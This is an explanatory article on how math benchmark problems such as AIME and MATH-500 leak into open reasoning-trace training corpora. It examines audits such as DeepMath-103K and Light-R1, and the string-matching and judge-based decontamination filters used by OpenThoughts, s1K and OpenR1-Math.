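# Benchmark contamination and memorized solutions in open reasoning-trace corpora

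## Reasoning-trace corpora, their sources and the kinds of overlap

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length, in what is called a reasoning trace, before it answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose traces anyone could read, and showed that much smaller models improve sharply when trained on such traces. Within weeks other groups were publishing trace corpora, which are datasets of problems paired with reasoning traces. The model that wrote the traces in a corpus is called its teacher model. Many of the problems are mathematical, and a large share of those come from school competitions.

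Reasoning-trace corpora and the tests that researchers use to score models draw on some of the same sources. When a test problem, or a close version of it, is in the training data, a good score may reflect memory more than skill. This is usually called contamination. It also affects researchers who record what happens inside a model while it solves a problem, because they can mistake a remembered solution for one the model is working out.

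### What one record contains

*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes each training example as a triplet of a question, a teacher model's thinking, and the teacher's answer. Tags mark where the thinking begins and ends.

For an example, take a problem from Bespoke-Stratos-17k, a corpus whose page on the hosting site Hugging Face displays some of its records. Judy had 35 hits in a softball season. One was a home run, one a triple and five were doubles, and the rest were singles. What percentage were singles? The record adds an instruction to put the final answer in a box. A trace for this problem might run as follows (the wording is invented, and shorter than a real one would be):

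> 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 hits that are not singles, so 28 singles. That makes 28%. Wait, 28 is the count and the question wants a percentage. 28/35 = 0.8, so 80%. Check: 20% of 35 is 7, which fits.

The answer, 80%, follows the trace. A checking program or a second model then compares it with a reference answer, and the record goes into the corpus if the two answers match.

Real traces are long. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected traces for 59,029 questions, and the thinking averaged about 3,600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Not every corpus excludes wrong solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues kept them because they wanted to capture the reasoning process, and their grader judged only 53.6% of the final 1,000 solutions correct.

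### From contest papers to corpora

Much of this material comes originally from the Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a website where students discuss competition mathematics. *BRIGHT* (2024) describes the AoPS wiki as a place where users post problems and solutions from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the International Mathematical Olympiad and other contests.

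Numina, a group formed in late 2023 to build open models and datasets for mathematics, collected problems of this kind on a large scale. Hugging Face's *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize* describes the method. The team gathered exam PDFs and posts from mathematics forums. They ran character recognition on the PDFs, split the text into problem–solution pairs, translated it into English, rewrote each solution step by step and standardized the format of the final answers. In 2024 they released the dataset, NuminaMath-CoT, which has about 860,000 problems. It contains ordinary worked solutions, without the long exploratory thinking of a reasoning model. Later corpora contain the same problems with new solutions generated by a teacher model.

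According to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the dataset contains Chinese high-school exercises, olympiad-style problems, AoPS forum posts, and two collections that researchers already used as benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K (a set of grade-school word problems). It also contains synthetic problems, many of them generated from MATH and from competition problems, so it included variations on benchmark material by design. Its successor, NuminaMath 1.5, has more than 900,000 problems and adds new metadata, along with olympiad problems that Numina verified by hand.

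OpenR1-Math-220k descends directly from NuminaMath 1.5. Hugging Face built it as part of Open R1, a project to rebuild the parts of R1's training that DeepSeek had not released. According to Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), the team took 400,000 problems from NuminaMath 1.5 and had R1 solve each one twice, in some cases four times, with a limit of 16,000 tokens per attempt. This produced about 800,000 traces in a few days on 512 H100 processors. A program called Math-Verify then compared R1's final answers with the reference answers and found at least one correct trace for 55% of the problems. It rejected some problems because their reference answers were blank or in a form it could not parse. The team therefore had another model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, check a portion of the rejected problems, judging only whether the two final answers were equivalent, and recovered 28,000 of them.

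The team gives the final size as 220,000 problems, in a default split of 94,000 and an extended split of 131,000 that adds easier sources. A reader pointed out under the post that 55% of 400,000 is already 220,000, before adding the 28,000. A team member replied that the Llama check had covered only the default split, which doesn't fully explain the discrepancy. The catalogue page, Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Math* (2025), lists 450,000 rows for the dataset and 516,000 for the unfiltered version. The corpus is still useful despite these inconsistencies, but anyone who wants to know which problems were in a model's training data must find out which version and split were used. The project's own model, OpenR1-Qwen-7B, was trained on the default split for three epochs.

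The filter probably also favours AIME-like problems, since it selects for problems that R1 can solve and that end in a short answer a program can check.

Bespoke-Stratos-17k is slightly older, from January 2025. Bespoke Labs copied the recipe of Sky-T1, a Berkeley project, but used R1 as the teacher instead of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ. About 10,000 of its problems are mathematical, drawn from the AIME, MATH and olympiad portions of NuminaMath. Sky-T1's rule-based parser often failed to find the answer in correct solutions and discarded them. *Bespoke-Stratos* reports that replacing the parser with GPT-4o-mini raised the share of correct solutions retained from 25% to 73%.

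Guha and colleagues began the OpenThoughts series by scaling Bespoke-Stratos up to OpenThoughts-114K, which has 89,000 mathematics questions and again uses R1 as the teacher. OpenThoughts2-1M includes 600,000 verified samples from OpenR1-Math. For OpenThoughts3-1.2M, they changed the teacher to QwQ-32B, which was a better teacher than R1 despite scoring lower on the target benchmarks.

s1K went the other way, towards smallness. Of the 59,029 questions in the initial pool, 30,660 came from NuminaMath, 11,999 from MATH and 890 from AIME papers of 1983 to 2021. Muennighoff and colleagues removed badly formatted items and any question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already answer, then sampled across subject areas with a preference for long traces until they had 1,000. Google's Gemini wrote the first set of traces. A week after the release the team had R1 write new ones for the same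 questions and called the result s1K-1.1.

Many more such corpora exist, and Hugging Face's *Reasoning datasets* lists some with up to five million traces. But they are closely related. A single contest problem can pass from an AoPS page into NuminaMath, from there into OpenR1-Math and s1K, and from OpenR1-Math into OpenThoughts2, and its trace can differ from one corpus to the next. A test problem that enters early in this chain reaches every later corpus unless someone filters it out.

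### AIME, MATH and MATH-500

The Mathematical Association of America runs the AIME every year for strong high-school students, and the top scorers go on to the national olympiad. The exam has two versions, AIME I and AIME II, with 15 problems each. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can grade it and a guess is rarely correct. The AIME 2024 evaluation set contains all 30 problems from that year. A widely used copy, which *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes, includes the official answers and detailed solutions.

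With only thirty problems in the set, each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a model that remembers three of them gains ten. Researchers often run a model on the set many times and average the scores, a practice that *Prune as You Generate* (2026) notes for small sets like this. Averaging reduces the noise from random sampling but doesn't correct for contamination, because the model answers a well-remembered problem correctly on every run.

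Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021, with 5,000 of the problems reserved for testing. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI selected 500 of those test problems to make MATH-500 and moved the rest into the training set. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* uses the same split of 12,000 training problems and 500 test problems. Those 12,000 must include about 4,500 from the original test set. The same is true of the pool behind s1K, which has 11,999 MATH problems. MATH-500 may still be a fair test of a model trained on such a pool, but the original 5,000-problem test is not.

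Benchmarks and reasoning-trace corpora draw on the same archives because both need hard, self-contained problems with undisputed answers. Corpus builders rely on these properties to check the teacher model's answers. Competitions have produced such problems for decades, and volunteers have typed them up and solved them in public. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), for example, took both the 540,000 training problems in its OpenMathReasoning corpus and its 256 validation problems from the AoPS forums. To limit the risk of overlap, the team took the validation problems only from competitions held in 2024 and 2025.

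Some problems also appear in more than one archive. *SABER-Math* (2026) combined official competition sources, AoPS and a sample of NuminaMath 1.5, then removed about 17,000 duplicates across these sources, leaving about 283,000 problems. Its method compares wording, so 17,000 is best read as a minimum. *BRIGHT* also had to check its AoPS problems against MATH, by finding the closest match for each and judging by eye whether the two were the same.

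Choosing sources by benchmark score also favors those that resemble the tests, even when they contain no test problems. Guha and colleagues ranked 21 sources of mathematics questions by training a model on each and scoring it on AIME 2024, the 2023 AMC and MATH-500. NuminaMath came near the top, with an average score of 58.5. Because of the risk of tuning to the benchmarks, Guha and colleagues kept several, including AIME 2025, out of use until the experiments were over.

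### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

Suppose a test contains this invented problem: "How many positive integers less than 200 are divisible by 6 but not by 4?" The answer is 17, since 33 multiples of 6 lie below 200 and 16 of those are also multiples of 4. A training corpus could contain it in any of these forms:

| Form | Text in the corpus | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | How many positive integers less than 200 are divisible by 6 but not by 4? | 17 |
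| Near-duplicate | How many positive integers less than 300 are divisible by 6 but not by 4? | 25 |
| Semantic duplicate | A corridor has lockers numbered 1 to 199. A caretaker paints every sixth one red, then strips the paint from every fourth. What number of lockers stays red? | 17 |

An exact duplicate has the same text as the original. A near-duplicate has small edits, which may be harmless (a line break, a fraction typeset differently) or may change a number and therefore the answer. A semantic duplicate is the same question in different words.

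The usual way to find overlap is to search for shared n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The near-duplicate in the table shares a run of eight words with the test problem. String-matching filters have trouble detecting overlap like that of the locker version, which has no words in common with the test problem even though solving one in effect solves the other.

The three forms also help a model in different ways. A stored answer of 17 helps with the exact duplicate, helps with the lockers problem if the model matches it to the original, and is wrong for the version with 300. Storing the method makes all three easy.

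### Three different relations

People apply the word "contaminated" to corpora, to models and sometimes to experiments. The claims are different and need different evidence.

One kind of overlap occurs when the corpus contains test problems. Anyone who has both the corpus and the test set can look for matches without using a model. Decontamination, the removal of training problems that match an evaluation set, addresses only this kind of overlap.

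Whether a model was exposed to test problems depends on its whole training history, of which the trace corpus is the last and smallest part. Muennighoff and colleagues made s1-32B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1K. Alibaba had already trained the Qwen model on an enormous body of text that it has not published, so s1-32B could have been exposed to test problems even if s1K contained none. In 2024, the Numina team validated its models on recent AMC and AIME papers, citing possible contamination in the base model. A corpus may also contain a test problem that a particular model never saw, because the model was trained on a different split.

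*The model was exposed to the stimulus problems.* A stimulus problem is one that a researcher gives to a model in order to record what goes on inside it, whether or not the problem belongs to a test. Researchers often want hundreds or thousands of stimuli with known answers, and convenient sources are MATH, old AIME papers and the trace corpora. Decontamination doesn't prevent this exposure, because it removes only the problems that match a chosen evaluation set, and a model fine-tuned on the corpus still sees all the others.

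A model trained on one of these corpora has usually been trained on each question several times. Guha and colleagues trained for five passes on their larger datasets, and they found it useful to sample sixteen or more answers per question. A question with sixteen traces would then appear eighty times during training. Old AIME problems would be particularly risky stimuli for s1-32B, because its training set, s1K, included every AIME question that passed the difficulty filter and that Gemini had solved.

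Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1-32B to predict the traces and solutions but not the questions. A model trained this way might be poor at reciting a problem but still have a strong tendency to continue from it as the teacher model did.

### Recall and computation

Exposure means that a problem appeared in the model's training data. It does not determine how the model answers when given that problem again, because a model can be trained on a problem many times and still solve it by reasoning instead of recalling the solution.

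Recall means producing an answer or a solution mainly from a stored copy, while computation means producing an answer by steps that depend on the quantities given in the problem. In principle, the two can be told apart by changing a quantity and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. If 200 is changed to 300 in the divisibility problem, a model that computes should change its answer from 17 to 25, while a model that recalls may still answer 17.

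Many solutions mix recall and computation. A model may remember the method (count the multiples of 6, subtract the multiples of 12) and apply it to the new limit of 300. This counts as computation because the answer depends on the number given, even though the model recalled the plan. A model may also remember the answer and write a plausible derivation that ends in it, although those steps did not produce the answer. Some traces in the corpora may have come about this way, since teacher models could have memorized answers during their own training. All computation also relies on memory to some degree, as working out 28/35 requires remembered facts about division. The definition of recall therefore says "mainly", and it often makes more sense to ask which parts of a solution the model recalled than whether it recalled the whole.

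A written trace is weak evidence on this point, so some researchers look inside the model. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from these activations, such as whether the answer the model is about to give is correct. The most common kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If a probe can read the final answer from the activations halfway through a trace, the answer is present in some form at that point. But the probe's success does not show whether the model has just worked out the answer or has known it since training.

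## The DeepMath-103K audit of raw problem pools

A test problem can enter an archive long before anyone writes a reasoning trace for it. He, Liang and colleagues (2025) looked for test problems at that early stage, in the pool of 2,869,000 raw questions they had gathered to build *DeepMath-103K*. For several well-known evaluation sets, they found matches in the pool for nine out of ten test problems. The finished corpus has about 103,000 mostly hard problems, each with a checkable answer and three traces by DeepSeek-R1.

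### The pool and the contamination rates

The pool came from three published datasets: NuminaMath-CoT, MMIQC and WebInstructSub. The last two gather material from the web, and the team took only the parts from Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. Those parts had most of the hard problems. The paper names NuminaMath-CoT without qualification, but in their slides He and colleagues specify its olympiad portion. They used only the training splits of existing datasets and avoided any test material they knew of, so any test problems in the pool had entered the source datasets unnoticed.

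They compared the pool with 17 evaluation sets. These are the rates for eleven of them:

| Evaluation set | Share with a match in the pool |
|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 92.6% |
| AIME, 1983 to 2024 | 91.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 90.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 90.0% |
| MathOdyssey | 88.4% |
| MATH-500 | 76.6% |
| MATH | 67.7% |
| Minerva Math (undergraduate science and mathematics) | 35.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 33.6% |
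| GSM8K | 9.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 5.0% |

The other six, which include Chinese and Indian entrance exams, lie between 32.3% and 78.0%.

These figures are percentages of each evaluation set, not of the pool. For AIME 2024, 90% means that 27 of the 30 problems had at least one match among the pool's 2,869,000 questions. The figures for AMC 2023 and MATH-500 correspond to 36 of 40 problems and 383 of 500 (76.6%). A pool can contain nearly all of a test even if test problems make up very little of the pool. Even a hundred copies of each of the 27 matched AIME problems would make up less than 0.1% of this pool.

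MATH-500 is a random sample of the MATH test problems, so its rate should be close to the rate for the full test set. The two are nine points apart, far more than chance would normally produce, and the cause isn't clear.

### Embedding search with a language-model judge

The team searched for matches in two steps. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, with similar texts getting similar lists. He and colleagues used a small multilingual model to compute an embedding for each question in the pool, then retrieved the five test problems with the closest embeddings across all the evaluation sets. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then compared the question with each of the five and judged whether the two were the same question or a paraphrase. The team discarded the question if the model judged any of the five to be a match.

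The first step saves money by limiting the comparisons to five per question, or about 14 million in total. Comparing every question with every test problem would take thousands of times as many. The judge is needed because it is hard to choose a similarity threshold for embeddings alone. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that a high threshold misses reworded copies, while a low one flags unrelated problems.

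He and colleagues took the procedure from Toshniwal and colleagues, who proposed it in 2024 for the OpenMathInstruct-2 dataset. Yang and colleagues had already combined embedding search with a judge in 2023, using GPT-4 as the judge, and they also showed why matching strings isn't enough. They had a language model reword the GSM8K test problems until an n-gram check no longer caught them, then trained Llama 2 13B on the reworded versions. The model's score on the original test rose from 28.7% to 95.3%.

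Yang and colleagues searched in the opposite direction, starting from each test problem and fetching the training items closest to it. This takes less compute and is enough to find out whether a test problem has a copy in the training data. But if a problem has fifty copies and the search returns ten, at least forty stay in. Starting from the training questions is better for cleaning a corpus because every copy has a chance of reaching the judge.

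### Two matches that give nothing away

The paper prints two of its matches as examples of what this method catches and simple word matching would miss. Each match pairs two different questions.

In one pair, the pool question is a forum post by someone who wants to know how many routes lead from the top left to the bottom right corner of a 20×20 grid. The poster has seen a solution that uses "nCr", the number of ways to choose r things from n, with n = 40 and r = 20. The judge matched the post to an AIME 2024 problem that asks how many paths of length 16 across an 8×8 grid change direction exactly four times.

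A route across the 20×20 grid has 40 steps, and any 20 of them can be the horizontal ones, so the count is 40 choose 20, or about 138 billion. The same reasoning on the 8×8 grid gives 16 choose 8, or 12,870, which is too large for an AIME answer. Solving the AIME problem requires seeing that four turns cut a path into five straight stretches. If the path starts horizontally, three stretches are horizontal and two are vertical. There are 21 ways to split 8 steps into three stretches and 7 ways to split 8 into two, which makes 147 paths, and the paths that start vertically double this to 294. The forum post helps only with the general idea of counting paths by choosing. A model that had memorized the post and applied its formula would get the AIME problem wrong.

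The two coin problems are more similar. In the pool question, the task is to find the largest amount that coins of 3, 5 and 9 paise cannot make. The answer is 7, and the 9-paise coin is redundant because three 3s make 9. The AMC 2023 problem uses coins of 6, 10 and 15 cents, and the task is to find the sum of the digits of the largest amount they cannot make. That amount is 29, so the answer is 11.

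The stored answer is again useless, but here the method carries over. Both problems can be solved by finding a run of consecutive payable amounts whose length equals the smallest coin's value, because every larger amount is then payable too. The run is 8, 9 and 10 in one problem and 30 to 35 in the other. A model trained on a good trace for the paise question might well do better on the AMC one. Whether that counts as contamination depends on the definition, but He and colleagues asked the judge to look for identical questions or paraphrases, and the coin problems are neither.

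### What false matches do to the 90% figure

If the forum post was the only match for the grid-path problem, correcting it lowers the AIME 2024 count from 27 to 26, or 86.7%. If another question in the pool really was a copy, the count stays at 27. The coin problem would likewise lower AMC 2023 from 36 to 35 of 40. These corrections are small, but the other 26 AIME matches are a concern because the paper does not print them. Two examples picked for illustration can't give an error rate, but it is not reassuring that both fail.

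The rate is also sensitive to errors, because one false match anywhere in the pool marks a test problem as found. Suppose the combined evaluation sets had 20,000 problems. The 14 million comparisons would then average about 700 per test problem, and a judge that wrongly reports a match once in a thousand comparisons would give about half of all test problems at least one false match. The real errors can't be spread so evenly, since only 5.0% of GPQA and 9.8% of GSM8K had matches. Math StackExchange has few questions that resemble grade-school word problems but many about counting paths and making change, so false matches would be concentrated among contest problems.

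A false match removes only one training question out of millions, so a strict filter is a reasonable choice for He and colleagues' main purpose. But false matches matter when the same filter is used to measure contamination.

Later work suggests that a judge can do much better than in these two examples. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, tested several removal rules on 16 open mathematics corpora. Two human reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training and test problems without knowing what any rule had decided. They used separate labels for a changed instance (the same template with different numbers and a different answer) and a related but distinct problem. The coin match would probably be a changed instance and the grid match a related but distinct problem, and Xin counts removals of both kinds as mistakes.

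By this standard, 52 of 59 sampled removals were mistakes when the rule used only embedding similarity, with a threshold of 0.80. A rule that used a language-model judge for doubtful cases was much more accurate. On corpora and test problems that Xin had held back, 98% of the pairs it flagged were real overlaps, excluding pairs the reviewers couldn't decide. On the rest of the data, the figure was 95%, or 81% if undecided pairs count as errors.

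Xin's judge had four labels, including one for variants. The rule removed exact and near-exact matches without using the judge. For pairs the judge had compared, the rule removed the training problem if the judge labeled it the same as the test problem or as subsuming the test problem. For pairs the judge had not compared, the rule used fixed similarity thresholds. A judge limited to yes or no cannot label the coin problems as variants. That may partly explain what went wrong in the DeepMath check, though Xin did not test the same judge or the raw pool.

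Other teams have also gone beyond a single yes-or-no judgment. The pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) separates copies, paraphrases, leaked answers and leaked methods from mere similarity of style, and has the judge rate the severity. Only about 3% of the pairs that the similarity search sent to the judge were severe contamination, and the rest were milder cases or not contaminated. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) adds a second judge to recheck what the first one flagged.

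The DeepMath rates are still useful. *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (2025) also reports considerable overlap between NuminaMath-CoT and MATH. The 90% is best read as the share of AIME 2024 problems that have a copy or a closely related problem in the pool. The share with a copy is probably lower, but the audit doesn't report it.

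### Counts of MATH-500 problems in finished corpora

The DeepMath-103K paper reports a second comparison, on datasets that other groups had already released. It counts the problems in each dataset whose text is more than 90% similar to a MATH-500 problem. The similarity score is based on how many characters one must insert or delete to turn one text into the other. Most of these datasets are used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem and a program rewards it for a correct final answer.

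Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Light-R1*, ran a similar check while collecting data for their own reasoning models. They removed the digits from each problem and looked for exact matches, so that two problems differing only in their numbers would count, and they also looked for shared runs of 32 words or tokens. Three of the datasets appear in both audits:

| Dataset | More than 90% similar to a MATH-500 problem (He and colleagues) | Prompts matched to MATH-500 (Wen and colleagues) |
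|---|---|---|
| ORZ-129K (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 223 | 325 |
| STILL-3-RL | 160 | – |
| DSR-Preview (DeepScaleR) | 120 | 196 |
| DAPO-17K | 24 | – |
| Open-RS | 22 | – |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | 3 | 10 |
| The 59,000-question pool behind s1K | – | 244 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-17k | – | 125 |
| OpenThoughts-114K | – | 100 |
| s1K-1.1 | – | 3 |
| LIMO | – | 0 |

Both columns count items in the training data, so they can't be compared directly with the 76.6%. A dataset that contains the same MATH-500 problem twice gets a count of two. This may also explain why Light-R1 reports "tens of compromised questions" in MATH-500 in its text but counts of up to 325 in its table. The matching ignores digits, so one test problem can match many training prompts that differ only in their numbers.

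On the datasets they share, both audits found the most benchmark matches in Open-Reasoner-Zero, followed by DeepScaleR, with far fewer in OpenR1-Math. The Light-R1 counts are higher for each dataset, which is consistent with a rule that counts two problems as a match even if their numbers differ. The teams may also have downloaded different versions of Open-Reasoner-Zero.

DeepMath-103K itself scored zero in He and colleagues' string comparison, as expected after the much stricter check with the judge, but that score covers only the tests on the team's list. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) later found that a problem in the finished corpus, about 1,997 real numbers and the sum of their twelfth powers, also appears in the evaluation set BeyondAIME with the same answer, 189,548. BeyondAIME came out in June 2025, after the corpus, so the team could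 not have checked against it.

Overlap of this kind doesn't necessarily raise scores, at least in reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues removed the leaked problems they found in DeepScaleR and DAPO and retrained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each cleaned dataset. On MATH-500, the score rose from 73.0% to 75.9% with cleaned DeepScaleR and fell from 79.4% to 77.7% with cleaned DAPO. On AIME 2024, the DeepScaleR score rose from 16.9% to 23.4%, a gain of about two problems, and the DAPO score barely changed. The effect could well differ for trace corpora, because they give the model full solutions to imitate, while reinforcement learning of this kind only rewards it for correct answers.

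### Why Light-R1 found no AIME problems

The audits roughly agree that the corpora overlap a lot with MATH-500, some far more than others. Their results for AIME 2024 look irreconcilable. He and colleagues matched 27 of the 30 problems, but Wen and colleagues matched none from 2024 or 2025 in any of the eight outside datasets they checked, and describe both exams as uncontaminated.

The two audits differ partly because they searched different things. DeepMath-103K searched raw problem pools, while Wen and colleagues searched finished datasets. AIME 2024 is a headline benchmark for reasoning models, so the people who built those datasets had good reason to keep it out, and some had run their own filters. How builders process the raw material clearly makes a difference. Under the Light-R1 rule, Open-Reasoner-Zero has 325 matches to MATH-500 and OpenR1-Math has 10. An AIME problem could easily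 be in the raw pool and absent from all eight datasets, in which case both audits would be right.

The number of matches also depends on the criterion. The Light-R1 rule would not flag either of the matches that He and colleagues print, which is correct by most definitions, but it would also miss a real paraphrase. The AIME path problem is 42 words long, and changing one word near the middle breaks every 32-word run. Xin's comparison of different rules on the same 16 corpora gives some idea of the size of this effect. Exact matching removed 82 items, a rule based on shared wording removed 1,021, and the rule with the judge removed 1,314. Similarity alone, at the 0.80 threshold, removed 16,067. In the held-back sample, the wording rule found only 30% of the overlaps that reviewers had confirmed. A count of zero under a string rule is therefore good evidence against verbatim copies but weak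 evidence against reworded ones.

To tell how much of the AIME conflict comes from the pools and how much from the criteria, someone would need to run the Light-R1 rule on the raw DeepMath pool, which neither team did. People usually copy contest problems word for word, so if most of the 27 matches are real, a string search should find many of them, and the difference between the pools would explain nearly all of the conflict. If it found only a handful, most of the 27 would be related problems like the grid question rather than copies.

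There is some reason to expect well under 27 real copies of AIME 2024 problems. NuminaMath keeps its AMC and AIME problems in a separate portion, and if the slides are exact, the team didn't use it. Any real copies must then have come from the olympiad portion or from StackExchange posts. That is possible, but it would be surprising to find 27 of the 30 problems there.

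## String-matching filters in OpenThoughts, s1K and OpenR1-Math

Comparing text is a common way to keep test problems out of a trace corpus. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, which a language-model judge may not. But it can only detect shared wording, so the result depends on how heavily a test problem has been reworded and on the thresholds the corpus builders choose. Guha and colleagues describe their filter for OpenThoughts3-1.2M in unusual detail, with a formula, two thresholds and a trial on about 6,000 questions.

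### How the OpenThoughts3 filter works

Guha and colleagues compare each training question with each evaluation question in two ways and discard the training question if either finds a match.

The similarity test works on characters. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest string of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The formula is:

> similarity = 100 × (length of the longest common subsequence) ÷ (length of the longer text)

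A score of 75% counts as contamination.

For the n-gram test, the team splits both questions into tokens with the Qwen2-7B-Instruct tokenizer and treats any shared run of 13 consecutive tokens as contamination. In mathematical text, 13 tokens can be a short stretch, because a dollar sign, bracket or digit may take up a whole token.

Each test can catch copies that the other misses. Changing a word in every line of a problem leaves few shared runs of 13 tokens, but the similarity score stays high. Pasting the problem unchanged into a long forum post sharply lowers the similarity score because the post is so much longer, but the two texts still share many runs.

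Guha and colleagues call their score the normalized indel similarity (from "insertion" and "deletion"), but their printed formula differs from the usual one. RapidFuzz, a string-matching library, counts the characters one must insert or delete to turn one text into the other, divides by the sum of the two lengths, and subtracts the result from 1. This equals twice the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS) divided by the sum of the lengths. Dividing the LCS length by the length of the longer text instead gives what RapidFuzz lists separately as the normalized LCS similarity.

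The two scores agree when the texts are equally long. Otherwise the printed formula gives a lower score, so the filter removes less. Suppose a training text contains a complete 300-character test problem plus some extra words. The score stays at 75% or more with up to 100 extra characters under the printed formula and up to 200 under the usual one. Anyone reproducing the filter would need to check which formula the code uses.

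### Four edits to one equation

Take the test question "Find x if 2x+3=11.", which has 18 characters and the answer 4. If a training question has a 5 in place of the 3, the two texts share 17 characters in order. The score is 17/18, or 94%, well above the threshold, although the answer is now 3. The table compares this with three other training questions:

| Training question | Shared ÷ longer | Printed formula | Usual indel score | Answer |
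|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find x if 2x+5=11. | 17 ÷ 18 | 94% | 94% | 3 |
| Solve 11=3+2x for x. | 7 ÷ 20 | 35% | 37% | 4 |
| Which number, doubled and increased by 3, gives 11? | 10 ÷ 51 | 20% | 29% | 4 |
| Please help me solve this problem: Find x if 2x+3=11. | 18 ÷ 53 | 34% | 51% | 4 |

The similarity test removes only the question with a different answer. It keeps the other three, including an exact copy with a polite request in front. The n-gram test doesn't help here because the test question has only about a dozen tokens, too few for a run of 13.

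The example is a harsh test because the question is so short. A typical contest problem has perhaps 100 tokens, so an exact copy with a request in front would share dozens of runs with it. The reworded versions and the changed number would remain a problem at any length. A changed number affects the score even less in a longer text. Altering three digits in a 300-character problem leaves the score at 99%, so the score can't separate a copy from a variant with a new answer.

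### The trial on 6,092 questions

To choose the thresholds, Guha and colleagues built a set of questions whose status they knew. They sampled from MATH-500, GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). They left some questions as they were and altered others in three ways:

- They put the question in a longer context, such as a request for help.
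- They replaced several words with synonyms, numerical expressions with equivalent ones, and variable names with new ones.
- They changed the paragraph breaks, sentence order and punctuation.

This gave them 3,092 contaminated questions. They also wrote 3,000 original questions by hand to serve as clean ones.

The filter missed 12 of the contaminated questions and discarded 42 (1.4%) of the clean ones. Guha and colleagues call the 99.6% it caught a "true negative rate", though this is usually called the true positive rate. They also tried a lower similarity threshold and shorter n-grams, but these discarded significantly more clean questions.

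The filter handles light edits well. Even if all 12 misses came from one kind of alteration, and that kind made up only a quarter of the contaminated questions, the filter would still have caught more than 98% of the questions altered that way. But the team tuned the thresholds on these same questions, so the filter could do worse on new ones.

The alterations are also all mild, since replacing several words leaves most of a problem's text intact. The trial includes no translations and no complete rewordings, such as the lockers version of the divisibility problem. Translations matter for these corpora because Numina translated some of its sources into English. If a textbook publisher had translated an English contest problem into Chinese, and Numina then translated it back, the result would be the same problem in different words. A training problem still in Chinese would share little with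 the English original except its formulas.

Overlaps in real corpora seem much harder to find than the ones in this trial. Xin's wording rule found only 30% of the confirmed overlaps. That rule differs from the one used for OpenThoughts3, so the figure doesn't carry over. Still, much of the gap between 30% and 99.6% probably comes from the questions, since Guha and colleagues made theirs by editing copies and Xin's came from unaltered corpora.

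The hand-written clean questions may also have made the trial easier, because real contest problems on the same topic often share phrasing, some of which barely varies.

### Stock phrases in AIME problems

Every AIME answer is a whole number, so the exam has a conventional way of dealing with fractions. Take an invented problem about drawing two marbles from a bag of five red and seven blue. The probability that both are red is 5/33. An AIME version would call this probability m/n, "where m and n are relatively prime positive integers", and ask for m+n, which is 38. (Relatively prime numbers have no common factor, so the fraction is in lowest terms.)

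This wording can trigger the 13-token rule between unrelated problems. The closing words, "relatively prime positive integers. Find m+n", are too short to trigger it alone, at about ten tokens, but the words before them are just as conventional. In an AIME 2024 problem about a triangle and a circle, included in the dataset *math vault*, the length AP "can be written as the form" m/n, followed by "where m and n are". The typesetting code puts dollar signs around each letter and uses a command and brackets for the fraction, so the stretch from the fraction to the word "are" comes to about 15 tokens. If the marble problem used the same code, the filter would treat it as a copy of the triangle problem.

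This won't happen every time, because the code has to match exactly. A different command for the fraction, or p and q in place of m and n, can prevent a match. The number of false matches therefore depends partly on who typed the problems. The trial gives little idea of that number, because Guha and colleagues did not sample from an AIME test set and had no particular reason to use this ending in the questions they wrote by hand. The filter could wrongly discard far more than 1.4% of old AIME problems.

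The loss would also be concentrated in contest problems with fractional answers, which are among the most useful for practising for the AIME.

Other tools make an exception for common phrases. The text-cleaning tool documented in NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination* also limits n-grams to a length of 13 by default, but it ignores any that occur more than ten times, treating them as common phrases. That would protect the marble problem. But trace corpora take many of their problems from one another, and if a test problem occurs eleven times in the pool, the tool would ignore its wording too. It might be better to delete the conventional sentence from both texts before comparing them.

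### The 8-gram rule in s1K

Muennighoff and colleagues used a stricter n-gram rule for s1K, checking for overlap with MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2024 using runs of eight instead of 13. They write in their appendix that they excluded questions with "more than an 8-gram overlap", which could mean a shared run of eight or a longer one. Either version of the rule should have removed a good many old AIME problems, because the AIME phrase "m and n are relatively prime positive integers" has eight words, or nine with "where" in front.

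The counts in the question pool suggest that the filter did not remove problems just for sharing a stock sentence, at least at that stage. The AIME had one paper a year until 1999 and two a year from 2000, for a total of 915 problems from 1983 to 2021. The pool of 59,029 questions includes 890 of them, so at most 25 are missing, and far more than 25 use the stock sentence. The pool also has 11,999 of the 12,000 MATH problems outside MATH-500, even though MATH problems share many set phrases.

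The figure of 59,029 is most likely the count before filtering, but the paper's wording is ambiguous. The main text describes decontaminating "all samples", while the appendix describes comparing "the selected examples" with the benchmarks. The larger pool may therefore be less clean as training data than the final 1,000 questions.

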